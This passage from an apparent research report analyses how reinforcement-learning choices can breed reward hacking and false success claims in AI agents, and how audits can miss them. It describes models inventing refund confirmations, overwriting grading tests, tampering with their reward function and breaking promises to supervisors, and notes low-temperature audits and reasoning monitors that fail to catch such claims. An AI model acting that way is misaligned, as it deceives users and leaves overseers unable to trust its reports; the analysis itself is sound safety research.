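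### Training at different temperatures

Nobody seems to have measured how the sampling temperature used in training affects reward hacking, let alone false success claims. The available experiments measure its effect on correct reasoning.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 in a long training run on maths, code and puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already been trained on a stronger model's outputs. Early in the run, training at 0.6 became unstable, and the average reward and accuracy on a maths competition fell. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also did better late in the run, when the model was already strong. However, it only delayed the loss of variety in the model's outputs, and the researchers caution that the result may depend on the model.

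*T1* (2025) similarly reports that training at a temperature of 1 or below often collapsed after a few steps, while 1.2 worked better and much higher values hurt performance.

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried five sampling temperatures and found that training was stable only at a temperature of 1. At 0.3 and 0.6, the model's answers became too short and its accuracy fell, while at 1.2 and 1.5 the training loss kept rising. They attribute the instability to a mismatch between the policy that produces the samples and the one being trained. Unlike GRPO, their method fine-tunes a model on its own answers that are both correct and short, without subtracting a baseline.

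Such a mismatch could spread false claims even when the grader scores honest and false closing messages equally. Suppose a developer keeps both kinds for training, and the model writes the false one 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6, 66 percent of the samples are false. If the model learns to match them exactly, the next round of samples is 76 percent false and the one after that 87 percent. GRPO avoids this drift because equal rewards produce no update.

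Other researchers vary the temperature within a run. Zhuang and colleagues raised it only at tokens where the model was unsure what to write next. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 26.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent at a fixed temperature of 1 and 24.6 percent at 1.2. But on one of the benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 40.5 percent, compared with more than 50 percent at either fixed temperature. This method would not make a false claim with a probability of 0.001 more likely to be sampled, because the model is almost certain at the point where it chooses the honest message. The temperature would be raised there only if the choice were less certain, such as when the false claim had a probability close to 50 percent.

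Zhuang and colleagues also propose using different temperatures for different rollouts of the same prompt. When Kim and No tested this by cycling through temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4, first-attempt accuracy rose from 84.5 to 85.1 percent, while success within 64 attempts fell from 98.6 to 98.3 percent. These differences are small, but the effect on a rare false claim could be larger. A single-token claim with a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1 would appear 3.6 times as often with this cycling, and the hottest rollouts would produce the most.

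In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), the model learns what temperature to use from the same reward that trains its answers. This improved its reasoning. But if the grader accepted false reports, training would also favour the temperatures that produced them most often.

The closest evidence on reward hacking compares training algorithms, not temperatures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with a deliberately exploitable reward. At 2 billion parameters, models trained with GRPO were much less prone to exploit it than those trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser clipping, but at 8 billion the two were comparable. According to the paper, more exploration can help a model find better hacks instead of better solutions. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate exploration, because the algorithms differ in other ways.

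### Group size and the outputs a group misses

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare output, although a developer with a fixed number of rollouts must then use fewer prompts. Group size also affects how often training pushes a rare output down because it was absent. *F-GRPO* calculates the chance that a group produces an update without containing a particular rare kind of success. If the grader rewards a share s of all outputs, and the rare kind makes up a share u, the chance for a group of G rollouts is

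(1 − u)^G − (s − u)^G − (1 − s)^G

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two subtract the groups in which every rollout earned the reward or none did, because those groups produce no update.

Suppose the refund tool works half the time. The agent truthfully reports a refund in 50 percent of rollouts and falsely reports one in 1 percent. The grader rewards both, so the chance of a reward, s, is 0.51 and the chance of a false claim, u, is 0.01. The chance that a group updates the model without containing a false claim is 49 percent for groups of 2 rollouts, 92 percent for groups of 8, 72 percent for groups of 32 and 28 percent for groups of 128. In very small groups, all the rollouts often get the same reward, so the model doesn't change. Very large groups usually contain a false claim. In groups of intermediate size, usually only truthful reports are rewarded,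 which tends to make false claims less likely.

This protection disappears on an impossible task. Only the false claim earns a reward there, so s equals u and the formula gives zero.

*F-GRPO* reports a similar pattern from training Qwen 2.5 7B on maths with different group sizes. The model solved 75.0 percent of problems at least once in 256 attempts when trained with groups of 2, 64.1 percent with groups of 8 and 70.1 percent with groups of 32. First-attempt accuracy was highest with groups of 32. Correct solutions that the base model had rarely written lost the most probability with groups of 8.

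Their remedy shrinks the update from groups in which many rollouts succeeded by multiplying each advantage by (1 − share rewarded)^γ, usually with γ at 0.5. This raised the result for groups of 8 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. The formula preserves rare successes whether or not they are genuine, so a group of 16 with 14 genuine successes would keep only 35 percent of its usual weight, while one with a single rewarded false claim would keep 97 percent.

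### Looser clipping and entropy bonuses

Clipping matters when a developer makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. Under the usual upper limit of 20 percent, a false claim that starts with a probability of 0.001 would need about 34 batches to reach one half, even if each batch raised its probability by the full 20 percent. With an upper limit of 40 percent, it would need about 19. *Scaling Up RL* found that the looser limit gave the best validation results and helped keep the model's outputs varied. UK AISI also loosened its upper limit when it trained models on documents about hacks.

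An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. Common implementations calculate it from the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, so it can raise the probability of a token that no rollout has used. This is an exception to the premise that unsampled outputs contribute nothing to the update.

In the two-message example, the bonus pushes the log-odds of a rare false claim up in proportion to

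c log((1 − p)/p)

where c is the weight of the bonus. On the same scale, the push from the reward is D, the reward gap. With c at 0.002 and p at 0.001, the bonus is about one-seventieth as strong as a reward gap of 1. It would add little where the grader already favours the false claim. Where the grader scores both messages equally, it would slowly move them towards even odds.

In a real vocabulary, the entropy bonus also raises the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a bonus with a weight of 0.002 while training Qwen 2.5 32B on maths. The model's best average score on five benchmarks was 23.3 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for GRPO without the bonus. In *F-GRPO*, a tuned entropy bonus raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts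 from 64.1 to 69.5 percent. The effect appears to depend on the model and how the developer sets the bonus.

Huang and colleagues argue that total randomness matters less than which unlikely tokens survive. Ordinary GRPO training suppressed low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often start a new line of reasoning. They added a penalty that kept these words from disappearing while leaving out tokens that were probably noise. With this penalty, Qwen 3 14B averaged 60.2 percent on the five benchmarks, compared with 57.5 percent for the next best method, and a larger model trained stably for 3,000 steps.

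This is good evidence that unlikely tokens help a model keep finding correct answers, but the method protects only some of them. It treats a token as noise if its probability is at most 2 percent of the most likely token's. A false claim that depends on one token with a probability of 0.001 would fall below this threshold and get no protection. If the claim instead required three tokens with a probability of 10 percent each, all three would pass the threshold. The method could then keep the claim available even while the grader penalised it, provided those tokens were also among the least likely in the batch.

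### Auditing at the wrong temperature

Developers often test a model at a lower temperature than they use in training. *Scaling Up RL* trained at 1.2 and evaluated at 0.6, while Huang and colleagues used 0.6 for two of their benchmarks and greedy decoding for the other three. These are reasonable ways to measure accuracy, but they can hide a rare behaviour that the model regularly produces during training.

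Suppose again that the false claim depends on one token with a probability of 0.001. If the agent trains on tasks it cannot complete, with 256 rollouts per step at a temperature of 1, the claim will appear about once every four steps. An auditor who samples the same tasks at 0.6 would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, compared with 3,000 at a temperature of 1. With 3,000 rollouts at 0.6, the auditor's chance is 3 percent. If the developer trains at 1.2, the claim is more than 300 times as common in training as in the audit.

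A setting called top-p can prevent the audit from ever finding the false claim. In its evaluations, *Scaling Up RL* used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 percent and discards the rest. The honest token, at 99.9 percent, would pass that limit by itself, so the false claim could never appear, however many rollouts the auditor drew. Zhao and colleagues used the same value in training, which would also keep the claim out of the training rollouts for as long as it stayed that rare.

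Behaviour under the two settings can also diverge during training. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which evaluation accuracy fell from about 75 to 58.4 percent while training accuracy stayed high. The paper calls this reward hacking and attributes it to the difference between training samples and standard decoding, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model exploited the grader.

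An auditor who wants to know which false claims the reward could reinforce should therefore copy the training sampler exactly, including its temperature, top-p and prompts. A second test with the settings planned for release would show how often users are likely to see such claims.

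## How training can produce claims the starting model never made

The sampling argument does not show that a trained habit of false reporting must already be present in the starting policy, though people sometimes read it that way. Later training may therefore produce false success claims even if a developer tested the starting policy thoroughly and found none.

The experiment by Khalifa and colleagues seems to support this. Most of their models either never learned to hack or did so only after fine-tuning on data that contained a few hacks. The researchers conclude that most off-the-shelf models have no strong tendency to hack and can still benefit from training with an imperfect reward. But each hack in that experiment required a simple edit to a file, with no milder version for a model to learn first. False success claims vary in degree, and they share most of their wording with true ones.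 Each of these properties gives training a way to produce claims that the starting model almost never makes.

### From overstatement to invention

Each update uses rollouts from the current policy, which earlier updates have changed. Once training has reinforced a mild false claim, more serious ones may start to appear in the rollouts.

Suppose the grader for the agent with the broken refund tool sees only the closing message and gives higher scores to more definite good news. An honest failure report scores 0, a vague assurance that the money should arrive soon scores 1, a flat claim that the agent has sent it scores 2, and a flat claim with an invented confirmation number scores 3. The starting policy gives at least a vague assurance in 1 percent of rollouts. It makes a flat claim in 1 percent of those, and it adds a confirmation number to 1 percent of its flat claims.

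| Closing message | Rate in the starting policy | Rate once the message above it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Vague assurance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Flat false claim | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Flat claim with an invented number | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100 |

With a learning rate of 1, the plain-gradient formula gives about 216 units of time for a message to rise from 1 to 99 percent, and half that time to reach 50 percent. If each message has to take over before the next can grow, invented numbers reach 50 percent after about 540 units. Moving straight from honest reports to invented numbers would take about 333,000 units, even though the reward gap would be 3 instead of 1.

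An auditor who drew 3,000 rollouts from this starting policy would see about 30 false messages, nearly all of them vague assurances. The auditor would have a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one flat claim and a 0.3 percent chance of seeing an invented number. The strong reading is therefore wrong about the final habit, although it is right that training needed some false messages to start from.

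The escalation also depends on the grader scoring each message above the previous one. If it scored vague assurances below honest failure reports, perhaps because customers find them irritating, training would suppress the first step and the later ones would stay rare. Learning to make the milder claim must also make the agent more likely to try the next one. An agent that has learned to write vaguely might be no more likely to invent a confirmation number than before.

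In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments open to increasingly serious exploits. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function, although no one had trained them to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of this tampering below 1 percent in environments held out from training. Retraining the models not to game the environments didn't eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

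A rate below 1 percent is low, but high enough for reinforcement to increase it. Even a behaviour that starts at 0.1 percent would take only about 1,000 units of time to reach 50 percent if the grader rewarded it. Uuk and colleagues consider the study weak evidence because its sequence of environments was artificial, and they doubt that the same conditions would arise naturally. Their doubt is reasonable, but a large training run mixes many tasks with graders of varying quality, and a model may learn to exploit the easiest ones first without anyone arranging them in order.

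Later studies support parts of this result but do not repeat it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models trained on demonstrations of low-stakes hacking, rather than on their own rollouts, went on to hack new environments in new ways. The other, Anthropic's production study, linked hacks learned in coding tasks to later sabotage-like behaviour, but researchers had given the model knowledge of the hacks. Neither shows a model progressing from mild to serious misbehaviour through its own samples.

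One of the environments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* comes closer to false reporting. Qwen 3 4B writes one-paragraph biographies, and the reward combines scores for the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and the quality of the writing. Adding a dubious fact can raise the first score more than it lowers the second, so the model can move towards invention in small steps, and it did learn to add many facts at the expense of truth. These errors are about historical figures, not the model's own work, but a grader that rewards detailed accounts of completed work could lead a model towards false claims in the same gradual way.

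### Rewarding one message strengthens others

The two-message model left out the effect of shared parameters. When tasks share parameters, rewarding a true success message on one task can make the same words more likely on another, where they are false. This effect could be the missing step in Smyth and colleagues' easy-task explanation.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose the agent has two parameters, a general tendency to announce success and a response to the refund tool's confirmation. When the tool works, the log-odds of announcing success are the sum of the two. When it fails, the log-odds are the general tendency minus a fixed amount, which makes a false announcement very unlikely.

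If the grader rewards the agent for announcing success when the tool has worked, training might raise the rate of these announcements from 90 to 99 percent, which multiplies their odds by 11. Both parameters have the same gradient, so each contributes half of the increase in log-odds. The change in the general tendency alone therefore multiplies the odds of a false announcement by √11, or about 3.3. If the probability of a false claim started at 1 in 10,000, it rises to about 1 in 3,000, even if the agent never made one during training.

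This effect is limited because, as true announcements approach 100 percent, more groups have identical rewards and GRPO stops updating the model. If the agent had announced success after every working refund from the start, there would have been no update to spread. Even a limited effect can lead to a habit of false claims if it makes them common enough for a careless grader to encounter and reward.

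In the Qwen 3 4B study, the model could overwrite the tests that graded it. The researchers checked every answer against the real tests, so they could identify every hack. In one set of runs they screened the hacks, which *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes as dropping the flagged answers from training. In another set, they penalised hacks by cancelling the 3 points for passing the tests, which left only the 0.5 points for valid code.

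Hacking stayed near zero with the penalty. With screening, attempts to overwrite the tests persisted and grew even though the update never included a reward for a hack. By the end of training, 0.9 percent of answers to new problems were hacks, compared with 79 percent in runs with no intervention.

The researchers suggest that screening removed the hacks but left related behaviour in place. The reward rules could explain why. An answer counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed the real ones. An answer that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem was not screened out and earned full reward. After screening, every remaining answer that overwrote the tests was also correct, so training would have associated overwriting with good solutions.

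In a large group of answers to a problem that the model solves 20 percent of the time, correct answers have an advantage of +2 and wrong ones −0.5. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20 percent before training. This example assumes that overwriting the tests is rare and doesn't affect whether the solution is right. With no intervention, every successful overwrite earns full reward and so has an advantage of +2. With screening, 20 percent of overwrites have an advantage of +2 and the other 80 percent contribute nothing, for an average of +0.4. With the penalty, the 80 percent count as wrong answers at −0.5, and the average is zero.

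| What happens to hacks | Average advantage of overwriting the tests | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +2.0 | 79% |
| Screening | +0.4 | 0.9% |
| Penalty | 0 | near 0% |

At a fifth of the usual strength, a habit that normally appears after 80 to 100 steps would take 400 to 500. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so a slow rise to 0.9 percent is about what we would expect. This calculation is rough, and the researchers ran each version only three times. They also did not test whether rewarded overwrites in correct answers caused the increase.

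The experiment shows that a behaviour can become more common without being rewarded itself, but it doesn't show that training can produce a behaviour that never occurs. The model did write hacks during training, and the researchers removed them. Some of its correct answers also redefined a test function, which was the part of the hack that training rewarded. The starting policy could already produce the parts of a hack, and training on harmless combinations of them seems to have made a harmful combination more common.

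A developer could create the same bias by discarding every transcript with a false refund claim. The remaining refund announcements would all be true and rewarded, so the agent would never receive a negative signal for announcing a refund after a failure. Scoring false claims as failures would provide that signal whenever another rollout of the same task succeeded.

The bias might be weaker for refunds than for code. Qwen 3 4B wrote its answers without reasoning first and probably couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so a habit learned on correct answers would carry over easily to wrong ones. When a refund fails, the refund agent has the tool's error message in its context, so it could learn to claim success only when there is no error. If it usually ignores tool output, a habit learned on successful refunds would carry over to failed ones much as it would for Qwen.

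### Whether long training reaches new outputs

Researchers disagree about a similar question for correct answers, namely whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. They usually compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, averaged over a set of questions. It is calculated the same way as the chance that a group of rollouts contains a given claim. If a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts on average, its pass@1 on that question is 0.1 percent and its pass@1,000 is about 63 percent. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k measures whether the model can reach a correct answer at all.

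According to Yao and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their starting models when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. Wu and colleagues observed the same reversal in puzzles about family relationships. With one attempt at each puzzle, the trained ProRL model solved 84 percent and its starting model solved 14 percent. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 88 percent and the starting model solved every puzzle. Training had concentrated probability on approaches that usually worked, but had lost some that occasionally solved the remaining puzzles.

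This narrowing seems to come more from the training method than from the data. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same maths dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. Fine-tuning raised pass@256 on the Minerva benchmark from 63 to 67 percent, while DAPO lowered it to 55 percent. DAPO still did better on the first attempt, at 41 percent compared with 36 percent for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach a model answers it would rarely have written itself, whereas DAPO trains the model only on its own samples.

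Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed the ProRL training method, argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon and report that prolonged training can reach new kinds of solution. Wu and colleagues found some support for this in graph-colouring puzzles with 20 vertices. The ProRL-trained model solved 88 percent of these at the first attempt, while its starting policy solved none. However, the starting policy solved 90 percent when it had 4,096 attempts, so it could already produce most of the new successes, though rarely.

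ProRL also periodically resets the reference model for its KL penalty to a more recent policy, which weakens the penalty's protection against rare behaviour. In the refund example with D = 1 and b = 0.1, a false claim that started at one in a million settled at about 2 percent. If the developer then resets the reference to that policy and continues training, the odds rise by another factor of 22,000 and the claim settles at 99.8 percent. The claim would still have to be sampled during the first stage, but after the reset it would appear in about one rollout in 50.

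Wu and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that some new successes come from combining skills the model already has. A puzzle may require several operations that the model can carry out separately but rarely gets right together. If it needs five operations and each succeeds 10 percent of the time, the complete solution appears once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each success rate to 50 percent, perhaps by using tasks that need only one operation, the complete solution appears once in 32 attempts.

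An agent could learn to write a convincing false report in the same way. Training on honest tasks might reward it for quoting tool output, listing test results and ending with a confident summary. An agent that has learned all three can write a detailed account of tests it never ran. The starting policy might have produced such an account very rarely because it was bad at formatting results, not because it avoided making them up.

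Another hypothesis is that some apparent discoveries are only improvements in format. The starting policy often wrote fractions or lists in a form the puzzle checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more flexible before comparing the models. Similarly, an audit that searches only for explicit false claims would miss those the starting policy made in vaguer language, and training might then appear to have created them.

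### Why a clean sample cannot prove absence

Wu and colleagues' results on a set of dice problems show how misleading a small sample can be. The starting model solved none of the problems with up to four attempts at each, 2 percent with eight, 54 percent with 2,048, and all of them with 8,192. A researcher who stopped at four attempts would have concluded that the model could not solve these problems and that training had given it a new ability.

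The Qwen 3 4B runs used 256 rollouts in each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in total. To be 95 percent confident that a run of that size would average less than one false claim, an auditor would need to sample about 153,000 rollouts from the starting policy and find no false claims. This calculation assumes the policy stays the same throughout training, but training changes it.

Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. The starting policy might have solved some of the questions that only ProRL solved if the sampler had been less restrictive.

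### When a milder claim gets in the way

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides of the debate by describing two stages of training. They derive the expected change in the logit z of an output v in one update:

E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

Here A is the advantage, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over every output u other than v. If the advantages average to zero under the current policy, the expression simplifies to η π(v) A(v). The update for a rare output is therefore very small, however well that output would score.

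In the first stage, which Yao and colleagues call exploitation, the model mostly samples outputs that are already common. Training makes the better ones more likely, but the best output is too rare to benefit and may become rarer still. By the second stage, exploration, the model produces the common output almost every time, so training can barely make it more likely. When the model then samples the rare, better output, that output scores above average, and training makes it more likely and the common one less likely. Training would therefore narrow what a model can do at first, but could widen it again if it continued long enough.

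In the refund example, suppose the starting policy writes an honest failure report half the time, a vague assurance almost as often, and an invented confirmation in 0.1 percent of rollouts. The grader scores these 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the plain gradient, the vague assurance grows first and takes probability from both of the others. The invented confirmation has fallen to about 0.06 percent by the time the vague assurance reaches 90 percent, and to about 0.02 percent by the time it reaches 99 percent. The invented confirmation starts to recover only when honest reports are less than twice as common as invented confirmations.

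In the earlier example, the vague assurance helped training reach the invented confirmation, but here it makes that harder. Reinforcing the assurance makes confirmation numbers more common if they tend to follow confident assurances. If the agent instead writes the two as separate kinds of message that compete from the first word, reinforcing one suppresses the other, possibly for the rest of the run. No one has measured which of these cases describes real false reports.

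The evidence for two stages is also mixed. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training and measured pass@256 on six maths benchmarks. On two of them, the model gained questions partway through and later lost them, the opposite of the predicted order. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70 to 73 percent, then fell to 67, though the rise is only one question out of 30. On a larger set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88 to 80 percent.

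Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the second stage, but the two ProRL models do not show a clear recovery either. The first version solved 36 questions that its starting policy had missed, but failed 163 that the starting policy had solved. The later version gained 48 and lost 175, so both versions had a net loss of 127.

Yao and colleagues propose preserving variety by updating only on samples with negative advantages, and report that this worked while keeping performance competitive. In standard GRPO, the updates' effects on the logit of a false claim that appears in no sample cancel out. Under this method they would not, and every low-scoring honest report would raise the claim's logit, though only very slightly if the claim is rare.

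### The precondition that survives

Training can teach a model to make false success claims that the starting model would not have produced in any realistic number of attempts. A false claim's own reward can strengthen it only if the current policy produces the claim and the claim scores above the baseline. Earlier updates may have made the claim common enough to sample by rewarding a milder false claim, a true message in the same words, or the separate skills that a convincing fabrication needs.

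## Whether early rates forecast later habits

The rate at which a model makes false success claims early in training can help predict whether the claims will become a habit, which kind will take hold first, and when this will happen. It is a less reliable guide to how common the claims will be at the end of training.

Suppose a developer trains two copies of the refund agent on refunds that cannot succeed, and the grader scores a false claim of success 1 point higher than an honest failure report. At the start, one copy makes the false claim once in 1,000 rollouts and the other once in 10,000. Under the plain gradient, the first copy makes the claim in half its rollouts after about 1,000 units of time, and the second after about 10,000. If the run ends after 5,000 units, the first copy makes the claim almost every time and the second about once in 5,000 rollouts. After 20,000 units, both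 make it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The starting rates predict which copy changes first and roughly when, but the final rates depend on how long the developer trains. If the grader scored false claims no higher than honest failure reports, neither copy would learn the habit from this reward.

The starting rate can still affect the final one. A KL penalty links the two, and Khalifa and colleagues found that one of their models levelled off at a lower rate of hacking when its demonstrations had contained fewer hacks. But predicting the final rate from an early one also requires knowing the reward gap, the penalty and the length of the run.

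No one seems to have tested any of these forecasts on false success claims. The available tests use coding exploits, planted keywords and broken promises.

### How much a clean test rules out

If an auditor draws n rollouts and finds no false claims, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of false claims is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. Finding none in 10,000 rollouts puts the rate below about 0.0003. But a training run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step draws 51,200 rollouts. At a rate of 0.0003, about 15 of them would contain a false claim even if training never raised the rate. On impossible tasks, GRPO would strongly reinforce each one.

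The bound also assumes that the auditor picks a fresh prompt at random for each rollout. Suppose the agent makes false claims in 30 percent of its attempts at one prompt in a set of 1,000, and never on the others. Its overall rate is 0.0003. An auditor who tests 100 of the prompts 100 times each has a 90 percent chance of leaving out the one that produces false claims. Testing all 1,000 prompts ten times each takes the same number of rollouts and has a 97 percent chance of turning up at least one false claim.

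An auditor who has too many prompts to test can try to extrapolate from the worst ones in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each prompt produces a given behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. In effect, they assume that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

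For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a false claim in 0.1 percent of attempts and the worst of 1,000 does so in 1 percent. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce a false claim 4.6 percent of the time and the worst of 100,000 will do so 13 percent of the time. A group of 16 rollouts on that last prompt would have an 89 percent chance of containing at least one false claim.

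Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across their tests, the method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Because the forecasts depend on only ten of the sampled prompts, they are sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

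This method could help a developer predict whether a starting policy will make a false claim on any of its training prompts. It can't predict what happens after training rewards the first false claim, because that reward changes the model and the method extrapolates only to more queries of an unchanged model.

### Estimating a rate too low to count

EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of coding exploits that a model almost never writes, and to use the trend in those estimates to predict which exploits the model would learn. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects the estimate for the increase.

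Suppose the refund agent starts its reasoning with "the refund probably went through" once in 100,000 rollouts, makes a false claim in half of those, and never makes one otherwise. The auditor would need about 200,000 rollouts to see one false claim. Instead, the auditor can take 1,000 openings from a second model that writes the phrase 10 percent of the time, and let the agent continue from each. About 100 openings contain the phrase, and about 50 of those lead to a false claim. The agent is one ten-thousandth as likely as the second model to write the phrase, so each false claim counts as 0.0001. The total divided by 1,000 is 0.000005, or one in 200,000, which is the agent's actual rate.

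The method depends on the second model writing the openings that lead to false claims. If the agent also makes the claim once in 2,000 rollouts after some ordinary opening that the second model never writes, the estimate will be about 100 times too low.

EleutherAI obtained its openings by a technique it calls reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on coding questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
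2. Let the donor reason before it answers, and keep the first few words of its reasoning.
3. Start the original model's reasoning with those words and let it finish the answer.
4. Count each successful exploit, weighted by the probability that the original model would write those opening words divided by the probability that the donor would.

Since the fine-tuning in step 1 contains no reasoning, the donor's reasoning should still resemble the original model's but lead to exploits more often. This worked fairly well. The donor's openings were far more probable under the original model than openings from a different model family, and they led to exploits more often than openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

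EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit and tested it on ten others. The researchers saved checkpoints during training and measured the true exploit rate at each by drawing ordinary samples. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 97,000 times too low |
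| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

Over the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. They became fairly accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly. Because a few samples can receive very large weights, some later estimates exceeded 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. A developer therefore couldn't use this method to certify that a training run is unlikely to encounter a hack.

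The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI tried to predict which types of exploit would exceed a rate of 10 percent at any point in training, as six of the 16 cases did. The researchers scored each case by how steeply its estimate rose over the first few checkpoints. The AUC, which is the chance that a case that exceeded 10 percent has a higher score than one that didn't, was 0.90 with the earliest cut-off. It was 1.00 when they added another checkpoint, which means that every exploit that exceeded 10 percent had a steeper trend than every one that didn't.

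This result is less impressive than it sounds, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material, which never learned to exploit anything, and two came from the model trained on exploits. So only 12 of the 60 pairs that make up the AUC compare exploits within the same model, which is the comparison a developer would care about. The method ranked all 12 correctly, but a random ranking of that model's eight exploit types would do so one time in 28.

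EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve. The model learned from exploits someone else had written, so it didn't have to find them itself. A real reinforcement learning run might also produce exploits that nobody was monitoring.

The study gives little support for predicting which exploit will come first. Four of the exploit types, mostly complicated ones, did not appear in ordinary samples until checkpoint 25, yet their early estimates were generally only a little lower than those for exploits that appeared sooner. The probability the model assigned to a written-out exploit predicted which types would emerge no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 and then 0.45. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of false reports based on the probability of a sentence such as "your refund has been sent", although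 a short report may be easier to assess this way than a program.

The main reason for the underestimates is that the donor's openings were about exploits, while the reasoning before most early exploits was not. At checkpoint 6, three of the four exploits found followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The same was true of 62.5 percent of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, but only 17 percent of 192 by checkpoint 44. The early cases looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in exploitative code, and later ones looked more deliberate.

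If false success claims develop in the same way, a monitor that searches reasoning for signs of deception would miss most of the early ones. Comparing the report with the tool log would catch them whether or not they were accidental.

### What an early o3 checkpoint would have predicted

Training may also change a model in ways that the rate of bad outputs doesn't show. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe a possible precursor to reward hacking in which the model learns to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether a flawed reward will accept it. A model with this ability could make false claims mainly where the grader was likely to accept them.

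Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a related change during the training of o3. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers studied checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents to change its beliefs. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse.

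They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

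At the early checkpoint, learning that the grader rewards completion instead of honesty roughly doubled the odds that the model would break its promise. At the late checkpoint, it multiplied those odds by about 68.

From the early results alone, a developer would probably have concluded that the model's honesty did not depend much on the grader. The early rate of broken promises would also have been a poor guide. Among the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the rate fell from 24 to 9 percent, so a developer whose tests seemed to reward honesty could have thought the problem was disappearing. The early checkpoint also broke its promise more often before the documents than after either set. Promise-breaking was therefore already common, and its dependence on beliefs about the grader grew during training.

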